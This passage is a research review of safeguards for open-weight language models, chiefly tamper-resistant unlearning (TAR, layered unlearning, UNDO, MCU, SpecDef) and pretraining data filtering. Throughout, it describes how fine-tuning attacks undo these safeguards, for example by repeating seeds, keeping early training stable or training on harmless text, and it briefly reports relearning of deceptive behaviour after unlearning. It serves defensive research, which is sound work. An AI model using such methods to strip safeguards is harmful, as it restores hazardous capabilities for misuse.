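In practice, the strength of a safeguard on an open-weight model depends on how much effort it takes to undo. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone the leading safety training and unlearning methods within dozens of steps, where a step is one update of the weights. Some methods are designed to resist this. Their developers often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other researchers attack them, the best last only several hundred steps.

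The two figures use different units, and a single step usually processes a batch of examples. At 16 examples per batch, 500 steps would cover 8,000 examples. Part of the gap may therefore come from the difference in units, and part from outsiders trying attacks that the developers had not considered.

Even a much stronger defence might not deter anyone. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are unsure whether the difficulty of getting suitable training data would be a meaningful obstacle. It was not an obstacle for the standard unlearning methods that Łucki and colleagues tested, because fine-tuning on harmless text was enough to recover the knowledge.

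Only one person has to remove a safeguard. Once they publish the altered model, anyone can download it without knowing how to fine-tune, and the original developer cannot recall it. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards.

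## Can unlearning be made to survive changes to the weights?

Researchers have made unlearning harder to reverse, but the defences that outsiders have tested failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The best newer results come from the teams that designed the methods. All of this work aims to increase tamper resistance, which is the amount of data, computation and skill needed to undo a safeguard by changing the weights.

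### Training against simulated tampering

One approach is to attack the model during training and keep adjusting it until the attacks stop working. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied a version of this called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They first used a method much like RMU to make the model unlearn a hazardous subject, then ran two nested loops.

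The inner loop plays the attacker. It copies the current model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps to bring the knowledge back. The outer loop measures how far the copy has recovered and then changes the original model so that the same attack would work less well. The outer loop ran 750 times, minimising

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}(\mathrm{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta)$$

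where $\theta$ stands for the weights that the developer will release, $\mathrm{attack}(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack, and the two $\lambda$s for the balance between resistance and usefulness. Working out exactly how a change in $\theta$ would affect the result of 64 later steps would be very expensive. TAR takes a shortcut: it calculates which way the attacked copy's weights ought to move, and moves the original weights that way instead.

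The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}$ matters a lot. An earlier method maximised the attacker's loss, but when Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack and then fell, so the attack still succeeded. TAR instead rewards the attacked copy for spreading its predictions evenly over all possible tokens. By the end of training, this held back the simulated attack at every step.

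The team then tried up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives average scores on the WMDP questions, where guessing scores 25 per cent. The last column gives the score on MMLU, excluding the subjects closest to the hazardous one.

| Subject | Original model | RMU after attacks | TAR after attacks | General knowledge, original → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 64.9 | 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
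| Chemistry | 47.8 | 46.0 | 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 42.2 | 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

TAR resisted most of the attacks, while RMU lost nearly all of its protection. TAR lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points, compared with about one point for RMU. It was also weaker against a common kind of fine-tuning that needs little compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. Tamirisa and colleagues assumed an attacker with a limited budget, because anyone who could spend a large share of the original training cost could train an unprotected model instead.

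### What happened when others tested it

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested the released TAR model for biology. They started with three attacks from the original evaluation, where two had failed and one had partly succeeded. They ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the order of the training examples. Each attack raised the model's score on hazardous biology above 60 per cent at least once. The original results were within the range of the new ones, so Tamirisa and colleagues had reported them correctly. But an attacker can run the same attack several times and keep the best result.

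Standard training software and small changes to the settings made the attacks more reliable. Much of TAR's resistance seemed to come from very large updates at the start of fine-tuning, which wrecked the model before it could relearn anything. An attack that kept early training stable avoided this. Fine-tuning on TAR's own retain set, which should contain nothing hazardous, also brought back much of the knowledge, so TAR had suppressed it without removing it.

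The damage to general ability was worse than the first evaluation suggested. The model's MMLU score fell from 65.7 to 55.0, but its score fell from 74.4 to 4.8 on school mathematics problems and from 54.7 to 21.1 on a programming test. It often produced nonsense in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" On MMLU, a model only has to pick one of four options, so the test can miss this kind of damage.

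Qi and colleagues also objected to averaging over attacks. A later version of the TAR evaluation covered 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset. Only two used the added-weights approach that reliably broke the defence, so they barely affected the average, even though an attacker would choose one of them.

They ask developers to say exactly which changes to the weights a safeguard is meant to withstand, and to test it with attacks designed for that safeguard. Developers should also repeat each attack with different seeds, report the worst result and measure a wide range of abilities. This approach is based on how safes are certified. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but it doesn't cover longer attacks or explosives.

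Two evaluations in 2026 came closer to this standard. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked a range of unlearned Llama models at five learning rates. At the lowest rate, TAR's score on hazardous biology reached only 31 per cent after 510 steps. At the other four, it passed 60 per cent after an average of 66 to 126 steps, compared with 23 to 40 for RMU, so TAR slowed these attacks by a factor of two or three.

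Rosati and colleagues also tested NPO combined with sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a model to stay unlearned under the worst small change to its weights. This combination lasted 43 to 73 steps at the same four rates, slightly worse than TAR. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, relays a claim that it is as robust as TAR and takes much less compute.

The other evaluation tests refusals rather than unlearning, but it includes a version of TAR. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, and for each one searched for the settings that made a model most likely to comply with harmful requests. They counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10 per cent. Under its worst attack, every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from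 0 to 1. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the TAR model scored only about 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45 per cent for the ordinary version.

### Unlearning in layers

*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) starts from a hypothesis about why retraining a model on some forgotten facts also brings back others. Ordinary unlearning may create a single mechanism that suppresses the whole forget set. Retraining on a few of the facts would then disable that mechanism and restore all the others.

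Their remedy is to unlearn in stages, so that the model develops several mechanisms. They divide the forget set at random into parts, say A, B and C. In the first stage the model unlearns A while it trains to keep B and C. In the second it unlearns A and B and keeps C, and in the third it unlearns all of them. If $F_i$ is the $i$th of $k$ parts, $R$ the retain set and $U$ any unlearning method, the weights after stage $i$ are

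$$\theta_i=U\big(\theta_{i-1};\;F_1\cup\dots\cup F_i,\;R\cup F_{i+1}\cup\dots\cup F_k\big)$$

During the first stage, the model has to fail on A and succeed on B, so it cannot suppress both in the same way. If an attacker later retrains the model on C, the retraining should undo the last suppression mechanism but leave the first one working.

The researchers tested this on Zephyr-7B, using RMU and the WMDP questions, and considered only models that lost at most 10 per cent of their accuracy on retained knowledge. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on one part after retraining on another, with either multiple-choice questions or ordinary text on the subject.

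| Retrained on → tested on | RMU, questions | Layered RMU, questions | RMU, text | Layered RMU, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C → A | 43 | 26 | 50 | 36 |
| B → A | 41 | 31 | 48 | 44 |
| A → C | 45 | 50 | 49 | 54 |

With RMU, the barrier works in only one direction. Retraining on C no longer brings back much of A, but retraining on A brings back slightly more of C than it did without the layers. The parts are random samples of the same material, so an attacker who gathers data independently would probably have something from each. Retraining on ordinary text was also the stronger attack, and such text is easier to find. When Qian and colleagues used a relative of NPO instead of RMU, the layers gave some protection in both directions.

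They did not test retraining on unrelated harmless text, which was enough to recover the knowledge in Łucki and colleagues' experiments. More layers would not necessarily help, because the model has to tell each part from every other, and the number of pairs among $k$ parts grows as $k(k-1)/2$.

### Unlearning followed by distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Developers often use it to make smaller and cheaper models. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it may not acquire knowledge that the teacher has but that never appears in those outputs.

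Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first asked whether unlearning would survive fine-tuning if it made a model behave just like one that had never learned the material. They trained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. They also trained a model with random starting weights to copy the same outputs, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The two models trained to copy behaved alike, so the difference must have come from what was left in the formerly bilingual model's weights. An arithmetic experiment, with multiplication and division in place of Korean, gave the same result.

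In practice, a developer who needs unlearning has no English-only model to copy. So the researchers distilled an ordinary unlearned model into a student that started with random weights. The student relearned the unwanted skill much more slowly than the unlearned model did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never learned it.

Distilling into a fresh model costs about as much as training one from scratch. A cheaper version, called UNDO, starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

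$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$ runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which erases the old weights. The damaged copy then learns from the unlearned model until it regains at least 95 per cent of that model's performance on the retain set, or has gone through the training data once. More damage gave more resistance but took longer to repair. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched a model trained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation and labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data. The idea resembles the noise defence that Siddiqui and colleagues tried on image classifiers.

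The results on hazardous knowledge were weaker. With Gemma-2-2B, a model of 2 billion parameters, UNDO slowed relearning of the WMDP material but lowered the MMLU score by an average of 4.88 per cent, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they trained too little, since they distilled on only 0.015 per cent as much text as Gemma was originally trained on. They may be right, but Korean is also much easier to separate from English than weapons-related biology is from the rest of biology. For a developer who already plans to distil a model, unlearning first adds little work.

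### Targeting minor components

A method from May 2026 works on a model's activations. Across many texts, activations vary a lot in a few directions (the dominant components) and only slightly in thousands of others (the minor components). Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, found that gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B mostly changed the dominant components. Relearning often reversed more than 90 per cent of the changes to these components, but much less of the changes to the minor ones.

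They derive this pattern from a simplified, linear model of training. After $T$ steps of relearning, the share of the change along component $k$ that has been reversed is roughly

$$1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along that component and $c$ is a constant. Suppose relearning has reversed 95 per cent of the change along a dominant component. Along one with a hundredth of the variance, it will have reversed only about 3 per cent.

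Minor component unlearning (MCU) therefore subtracts the dominant part of each activation before computing the unlearning loss, so that the loss pushes mainly on the rest. Let $\mathbf{h}$ be the vector of activations, $V$ a matrix whose $K$ columns are the directions to leave out, each of length one, and $I$ the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. In place of $\mathbf{h}$, the loss uses

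$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{minor}}=(I-VV^{\top})\,\mathbf{h}$$

Xiao and colleagues used Deeb and Roger's held-out-facts test, and the table shows scores on the held-out facts. "MLP Breaking" is an unlearning method that pushes the outputs of certain parts of each layer away from their original values. CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations) is an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the weight updates instead of the loss.

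| Method | Biology after retraining | Cybersecurity after retraining | MMLU (biology / cybersecurity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no retraining | 64.0 | 57.6 | 65.1 |
| RMU | 49.8 | 54.6 | 45.5 / 52.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 48.7 | 53.9 | 46.5 / 49.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 58.8 | 55.8 | 58.7 / 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 57.5 | 52.0 | 60.3 / 60.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 29.7 | 37.2 | 64.8 / 65.0 |
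| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 26.4 | 31.6 | 64.5 / 64.7 |

MCU alone made little difference. Most of the improvement came from CIR, and adding MCU gained a few more points. Together they left the model scoring close to chance on biology after retraining, with less than a point of MMLU lost, which is a far better balance than TAR achieved. The RMU rows are a poor comparison because RMU lowered MMLU here by much more than the one or two points its designers had reported.

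These results need an independent test before anyone relies on them, because TAR's first results also looked strong. The main experiments cover only retraining, so they don't show whether compression or unusual prompts would bring the knowledge back.

### Limits on slowing an attacker down

Rosati and colleagues also studied what this kind of defence can achieve in theory. In the worst case, the number of steps $k$ that gradient descent needs to get close to a solution grows as

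$$k\propto\left(\frac{L\,\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|}{\epsilon}\right)^2$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting point, $\theta_*$ the attacker's goal, $\epsilon$ the accuracy required and $L$ a bound on the curvature, meaning how sharply the slope of the loss can change. A defender can try to increase the distance or the curvature. Distance is difficult, because a pretrained model already lies close to good solutions for most tasks. Curvature turns out to be easy.

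A defender can replace a layer that doubles its input with one that multiplies by 2,000, followed by one that multiplies by 0.001. The output is the same, but adding 0.001 to the second multiplier now doubles the output, while adding 0.001 to the original 2 would barely change it. Anyone who fine-tunes this model has to take extremely small steps. SpecDef, the method Rosati and colleagues built on this idea, takes under 15 seconds to apply to ten layers of a model with 20 billion parameters.

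Rosati and colleagues proved that an attacker who knows enough can also rewrite the model to restore fast training, though this makes the model grow in proportion to its original size. The proof covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing training down, including SpecDef.

Even removing the information completely would not guarantee slow relearning. Deeb and Roger defined complete removal as zero mutual information between the weights and the answers. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives an example of a model that meets this kind of condition and still relearns the information in a single training step. Rewriting a model as SpecDef does can also change how fast it learns without changing the information it contains. A developer who claims tamper resistance therefore has to show how the model responds to attacks, as well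 as what its weights contain.

### Is added cost enough?

Anyone with enough data can undo any of these safeguards, since even a model that never learned virology can be taught it. People disagree about whether making this harder is worthwhile.

The argument for defences that stop only weak attacks is that most people who might misuse a model have little skill, time or money, and many other users would remove a safeguard only by accident. Hossain and colleagues tested a weakened attack of at most 64 steps, with 2 per cent harmful training data, which is roughly what might happen to a careless developer. After they tuned a defence called Booster against this attack, the harmfulness score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. Under the full-strength attack, the score still reached at least 0.82 with every defence they tuned in this way.

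*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) presents a method whose unlearning does not survive full fine-tuning but can be restored by applying the same weight changes again afterwards. This may help developers who adapt a model in good faith, but it does not stop someone who wants to remove the safeguard.

However, as Casper and colleagues pointed out, unskilled users don't have to do the tampering themselves, because one capable person can publish an altered model for everyone else to download. Hardened unlearning has also added little work for the person tampering so far. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), it kept the rate of deceptive answers from QwQ, a reasoning model, at about 4 per cent after retraining on ten examples. After retraining on twenty-five, which one person could collect by hand, the rate was above 80 per cent.

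Some of the reported resistance to relearning may not be real. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports relearning attacks on 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, while some others regained little because their general behaviour had already collapsed. Measured resistance also depends on the attacker's settings. In tests by Rosati and colleagues, an RMU model had not reached 60 per cent after 510 steps at the lowest learning rate, but passed it after 40 steps at a rate five times higher. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) proposes a newer defence but tested it on WMDP with 150 updates at one low learning rate, which is too short a test to show much about a determined attacker.

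On this evidence, tamper-resistant unlearning is a reasonable precaution against accidents but a weak one against deliberate misuse. A controlled trial would help settle the matter. Researchers could give people with different levels of skill a protected and an unprotected model, with the same budget, and measure how many of them obtain useful help on a safe stand-in for a hazardous task. If novices mostly fail with the protected model and succeed with the unprotected one, the protection has some practical effect.

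The trial would have to account for altered copies made by others. After a protected model is released, researchers could record how soon working copies without the safeguard appear online, how good they are and how many people download them. If good copies appear within days, a novice needs almost no effort to get one, however many steps the first attacker needed. Researchers also have to compare the safeguard with the attacker's alternatives, such as using an unprotected model of similar ability, or taking a model whose developer left the hazardous material out of training and teaching it that material from the beginning.

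## Does leaving the material out of training work better than unlearning it?

Leaving scientific knowledge out of the training data, which is called data filtering, works better than unlearning it, at least against people who tamper with the weights. Unlearning is usually judged against a model retrained without the material to be forgotten (the forget set). A developer who has not yet trained the model can aim for that result directly, and the main extra work is finding the material to leave out.

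The drawback of filtering is that the developer has to decide what to leave out before an expensive training run. If someone discovers a new hazard later, the developer can filter it out only by training again.

### How to find the documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, leaving out the kind of biology that the WMDP questions test. There were hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so the researchers filtered them in two stages.

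The researchers first had another language model list key terms, such as "pathogen", from the 24,453 documents in the WMDP biology forget set. A program then searched every training document for these terms. About 92 per cent of the documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training data. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, then judged whether each remaining document was about hazardous biology. The classifier used 0.83 per cent as much computation as training the model did.

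The strictest version did not use the classifier and removed every document the word list had flagged, which was 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final stage. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage and removed 4.96 per cent there. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered ones went through some of the remaining text twice.

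O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer to the WMDP questions scored 46 per cent, far above chance. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format that measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the options together.

The filtered models scored close to chance in the harder format. On the multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense did not noticeably fall.

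### What an attacker has to supply

The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that had resisted tampering well in earlier tests. Circuit breaking trains a model so that its activations on hazardous text point in a direction unrelated to the original one, while its activations on harmless text stay the same. They also tried a variant that disturbs the activations during training to provoke the unwanted behaviour, and trains the model against that behaviour.

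The researchers then attacked every model by fine-tuning it on the biology forget set for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The test was demanding because the filter's word list came from the same documents, so the attack supplied almost exactly what the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted the attack for more than ten times as long as the models with circuit breaking.

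The difference is clearer when the attacker fine-tunes on harmless text. Training on Wikipedia articles soon undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged. A filtered model has little suppressed knowledge to recover, so the attacker has to find the hazardous texts and train the model on them.

The attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost about a hundred dollars to rent. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be a bigger obstacle than computing, because a truly dangerous collection would be harder to assemble than the WMDP material, which was already expensive. But they do not know how good such a collection would have to be.

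### When the hazardous text is in the prompt

Someone who downloads a model trained on filtered data can still give it the missing material by connecting it to a search engine or pasting in a research paper. The model can then use that material.

To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Models with circuit breaking still did badly, because the method disrupts how a model processes any text on the subject, including text in the prompt.

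| Defence | Hazardous fine-tuning | Answer in the prompt | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Resists | Fails | Fails |
| Circuit breaking | Fails | Resists | Fails |
| Filtering and circuit breaking | Resists | Resists | Fails |

Adding unlearning to filtering makes sense because each method makes up for the other's weakness. But none of the defences withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the documents.

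O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could simply read it, so the model may add little. This argument is weaker for a strong model, which could explain the document to a novice or combine it with many others. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences, but advises developers not to rely on it alone.

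### Filtering words instead of documents

Hazardous passages also appear in documents about other subjects. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from phrases quoted in a few of its English training documents. A filter that removes whole documents has to either let such passages through or discard a lot of harmless text.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, as a safe stand-in for a hazardous subject, in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. A classifier marked each token as medical or not. In the simpler version, called loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. Its training loss is

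$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_t m_t\,\log\pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the $t$th token, $x_{<t}$ the text before it, and $m_t$ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. In the stricter version, called removal, a placeholder also replaces the medical tokens, so the model never reads them at all.

Rathi and Radford express the effect as a slowdown in training. If a filtered model trained with computation $C$ reaches a loss $\ell$ on medical text, and an unfiltered one would have reached that loss with computation $C_0(\ell)$, then

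$$\text{slowdown}=\frac{C}{C_0(\ell)}$$

In the largest models, filtering documents reduced medical knowledge, as measured by loss, to that of an ordinary model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. Removing tokens reduced it to that of one trained with less than 1/7,000. Loss somewhat overstates the effect because filtering acts on it directly, so the models were also asked questions. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, and one said that bone cysts are a type of bacteria, but they did only slightly worse in biology.

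They then fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until their loss matched an unfiltered model's. The table shows how many tokens this took, compared with a model unlearned with RMU.

| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Filtering documents | 1.5 |
| Filtering tokens, loss masking | 3 |
| Filtering tokens, removal | 13 |

Filtering documents was only slightly better than unlearning here, whereas its advantage in *Deep Ignorance* was tenfold. The two studies used different unlearning methods and measured different things. *Deep Ignorance* measured correct answers to specialised questions, while this study measured loss on medical papers, which also falls when a model picks up their vocabulary and style. The advantage of filtering therefore depends a lot on the filter and the test.

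Filtering became more effective as the models grew. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found a similar trend in models that predict protein sequences rather than text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made these models worse at viral proteins but not at others, and the effect grew with model size, up to 3 billion parameters.

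Whether the trend continues is uncertain. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, has about 3 trillion parameters, over 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Rathi and Radford worry that a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. They also found that even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter classifier can make up for this, but it also removes more harmless text.

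### Suppressing knowledge during training

O'Brien and colleagues tried to improve on filtering by adding false information about hazardous biology to the training data. They hoped that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. This gave no clear benefit, and some of the models scored higher on questions about hazardous biology afterwards. The researchers suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

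Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with gradient ascent, which they alternated with ordinary training on filtered text. The subject to remove was again medicine. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way took more than 20 times as many tokens of medical text to reach an unfiltered model's loss as a model trained only on filtered text. Stronger suppression also made the model worse at predicting the text it was supposed to learn, but this trade-off improved as models got larger.

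This is a large gain from a method that tends to wreck finished models. The ordinary training in between presumably repairs much of the damage. The attack is still worth repeating at many learning rates, as other researchers did with TAR.

Gradient routing lets the model learn the hazardous material but tries to confine it to one part of the network. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. With gradient routing, examples labelled as hazardous can change only a chosen set of weights, which the developer deletes or disables before release. Rathi and Radford note that this could in principle tolerate poor labels, because once part of the network specialises in a subject, the model may also process and learn unlabelled hazardous text there.

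A developer could train one model, keep the full version for trusted users, and publish a copy with the part cut out. For open weights, the important test, as with filtering, is how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the knowledge. If traces of it remain in the other weights, relearning could be quick.

### A weak result in gpt-oss

Casper and colleagues cite gpt-oss, which OpenAI released with open weights in 2025, as a case where filtering was ineffective. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards from an earlier model, GPT-4o, and that it cut several biology datasets to about half their size.

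Halving the biology data in gpt-oss's training seems to have made little difference. o4-mini, a closed model that did about as well on general tests, had trained on the full biology datasets, and the two models scored similarly on biology after both were trained to stop refusing.

This is weak evidence against filtering, because halving a dataset is very different from removing a subject. A fact that appears in 200 papers will still appear in about 100 after halving, which may be enough for a large model to learn it. The comparison also did not test the filters for hazardous text, only the halved datasets. To test the filters, OpenAI would have to train a second gpt-oss without them.

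Wallace and colleagues also simulated an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars by training gpt-oss further on biology tasks and teaching it to use a web browser better. This resembles the combination of fine-tuning and supplied documents that had defeated every defence in *Deep Ignorance*. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one of the company's own biology tests and scored lower than o3 on the rest. OpenAI went ahead with releasing gpt-oss. These results reflect the model's general ability in 2025 as much as the effect of the filter.

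According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, several developers report filtering harmful text from their training data, but the public does not know the details of their methods or how well they work. The institute, which took part in *Deep Ignorance*, still ranks careful selection of training data as one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models.

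### Why hacking skill is harder to leave out

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that succeeds at a task. Moonshot kept the general programming material.

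Moonshot then tested the model on exploiting real software flaws. A version without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released model solved 81 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 per cent. The cuts therefore doubled the model's failure rate but removed only about a sixth of the gain it would otherwise have made over K3.

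Other tests also show a large gain despite the cuts. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that K3.1 Pro scored 95 per cent on one cybersecurity benchmark, up from 58 per cent for K3, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis.

The timing of the cuts may explain part of this. The Kimi launch announcement describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with a great deal of further training, so whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining was already in the weights. Moonshot did not test leaving the material out from the beginning, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology.

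Even then, hacking would probably be harder to remove than virology. Much of virology consists of experimental findings, and a model cannot easily work out which mutations help a virus spread through the air if it wasn't trained on those findings. But anyone who understands a program's code can find a flaw in it. Suppose a program reserves memory for a 64-character name and then copies in whatever the user types without checking its length. To fix this bug, a programmer has to understand that a longer name will overwrite the memory next to it, and an attacker exploits the same fact. A model can also run the program, see how it fails and try again, which it practises when it learns to debug.

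K3.1 Pro's other scores fit this explanation. Franzen reports that its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests general programming work, rose from 13 to 67 per cent. But both scores could have risen for other reasons. Casper and colleagues still consider whether filtering can limit skills so closely tied to useful ones an open question. Researchers could settle it by training small models on different amounts of ordinary programming, without any security material, and then measuring their hacking skill.

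### Filtering for propensities

In Casper and colleagues' reading of the research, filtering out a whole field of science or engineering can produce a lasting safeguard, but filtering against a propensity, such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests, does not. Filtering out a narrow scientific topic has not lasted either.

Most of the evidence on propensities comes from two 2025 studies, by Pratyush Maini and colleagues and by Kenneth Li and colleagues. Both teams trained models of under 2 billion parameters on text filtered to remove toxic and other harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues report that, after safety training, models trained on filtered text were sometimes easier to manipulate with certain hostile prompts than models trained on unfiltered text. They ran their own attacks on Maini's models and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant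 to fine-tuning. A few examples of the unwanted behaviour in the prompt could also bring it out.

Both teams suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this is true of propensities but not of precise knowledge. A model can learn a particular laboratory technique only from the few documents that describe it, but it needs no special knowledge to be insulting.

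An experiment by Rathi and Radford helps explain the difference. They trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model that had never trained on the medical tokens learned this best, refusing new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. They suggest this was because it only had to distinguish words it had trained on from words it had not. It could not identify toxic text this way, because most insults use words that also appear in harmless sentences.

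If the same explanation holds, a filtered model should struggle to make distinctions within the missing subject, and the models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. The method of filtering also mattered. The model trained without medical documents learned the rule badly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

Social bias is likely to be at least as hard to filter out as toxicity. A developer could remove every hateful web page and still keep the news stories, job adverts and biographies from which a model learns to associate nurses with women.

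## Which harms have a target that can be unlearned?

Unlearning is well suited to harms that come from something specific in a model, such as one person's medical history. It is much less suited to social bias and least suited to effects on democracy.

For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 specialists how well 27 safety measures would reduce four kinds of risk, including weapons, discrimination and harm to democratic processes. Most of the written comments on unlearning were sceptical. Several experts thought it could help against weapons or cyberattacks, where a developer can target particular knowledge. Others doubted that it would do much about bias or harm to democratic processes, which they found harder to define.

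These are opinions, and the survey may have encouraged them by describing unlearning as the removal of "specific harmful capabilities", with pathogen design as the example. The respondents also made much the same comment about identity checks on users and filters on a model's inputs and outputs, so part of their doubt concerns diffuse harms in general. They were more hopeful about reducing bias by selecting training data carefully and by training a model to avoid harmful replies. The case against unlearning in particular has to be based on how it works.

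### Knowledge, capabilities and propensities

Knowledge is information, such as the date of an earthquake. A capability is something a model can do, usually by combining many pieces of knowledge. A propensity is what a model tends to do when it could do several things.

A model that writes job references, for example, can write a convincing letter and has learned that many people associate nursing with women. It may also tend to praise women for their warmth and men for their judgement, and only this tendency is a bias. Deleting the ability to write letters would make the model useless for writing references, and deleting the knowledge about nursing might not end the tendency.

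Deleting the knowledge could even backfire. Barez and colleagues warn that a model which has lost its knowledge of a type of security flaw may fail to recognise and avoid similar flaws in new situations. A model with no knowledge of a stereotype might likewise repeat it without recognising it.

Barez and colleagues describe knowledge as fairly localised in a model and capabilities as more widely spread, though the difference is one of degree, because a capability can draw on several subjects at once. They think a model's values also emerge from its broader knowledge and capabilities, which is why they have doubts about changing values through unlearning.

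A propensity is hard to put into a forget set because it may not appear in any single output. Suppose a model writes reference letters for 100 women and 100 equally warm men, and describes 60 of the women as warm but only 30 of the men. Each of the 60 letters may be accurate, so the developer has no obvious reason to put any of them in the forget set. If the developer makes the model use "warm" half as often in all letters, the counts fall to 30 and 15, and women are still described as warm twice as often as men.

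### Five mismatches

Bogen and colleagues identify five mismatches between what people hope to achieve with unlearning and what the methods can do.

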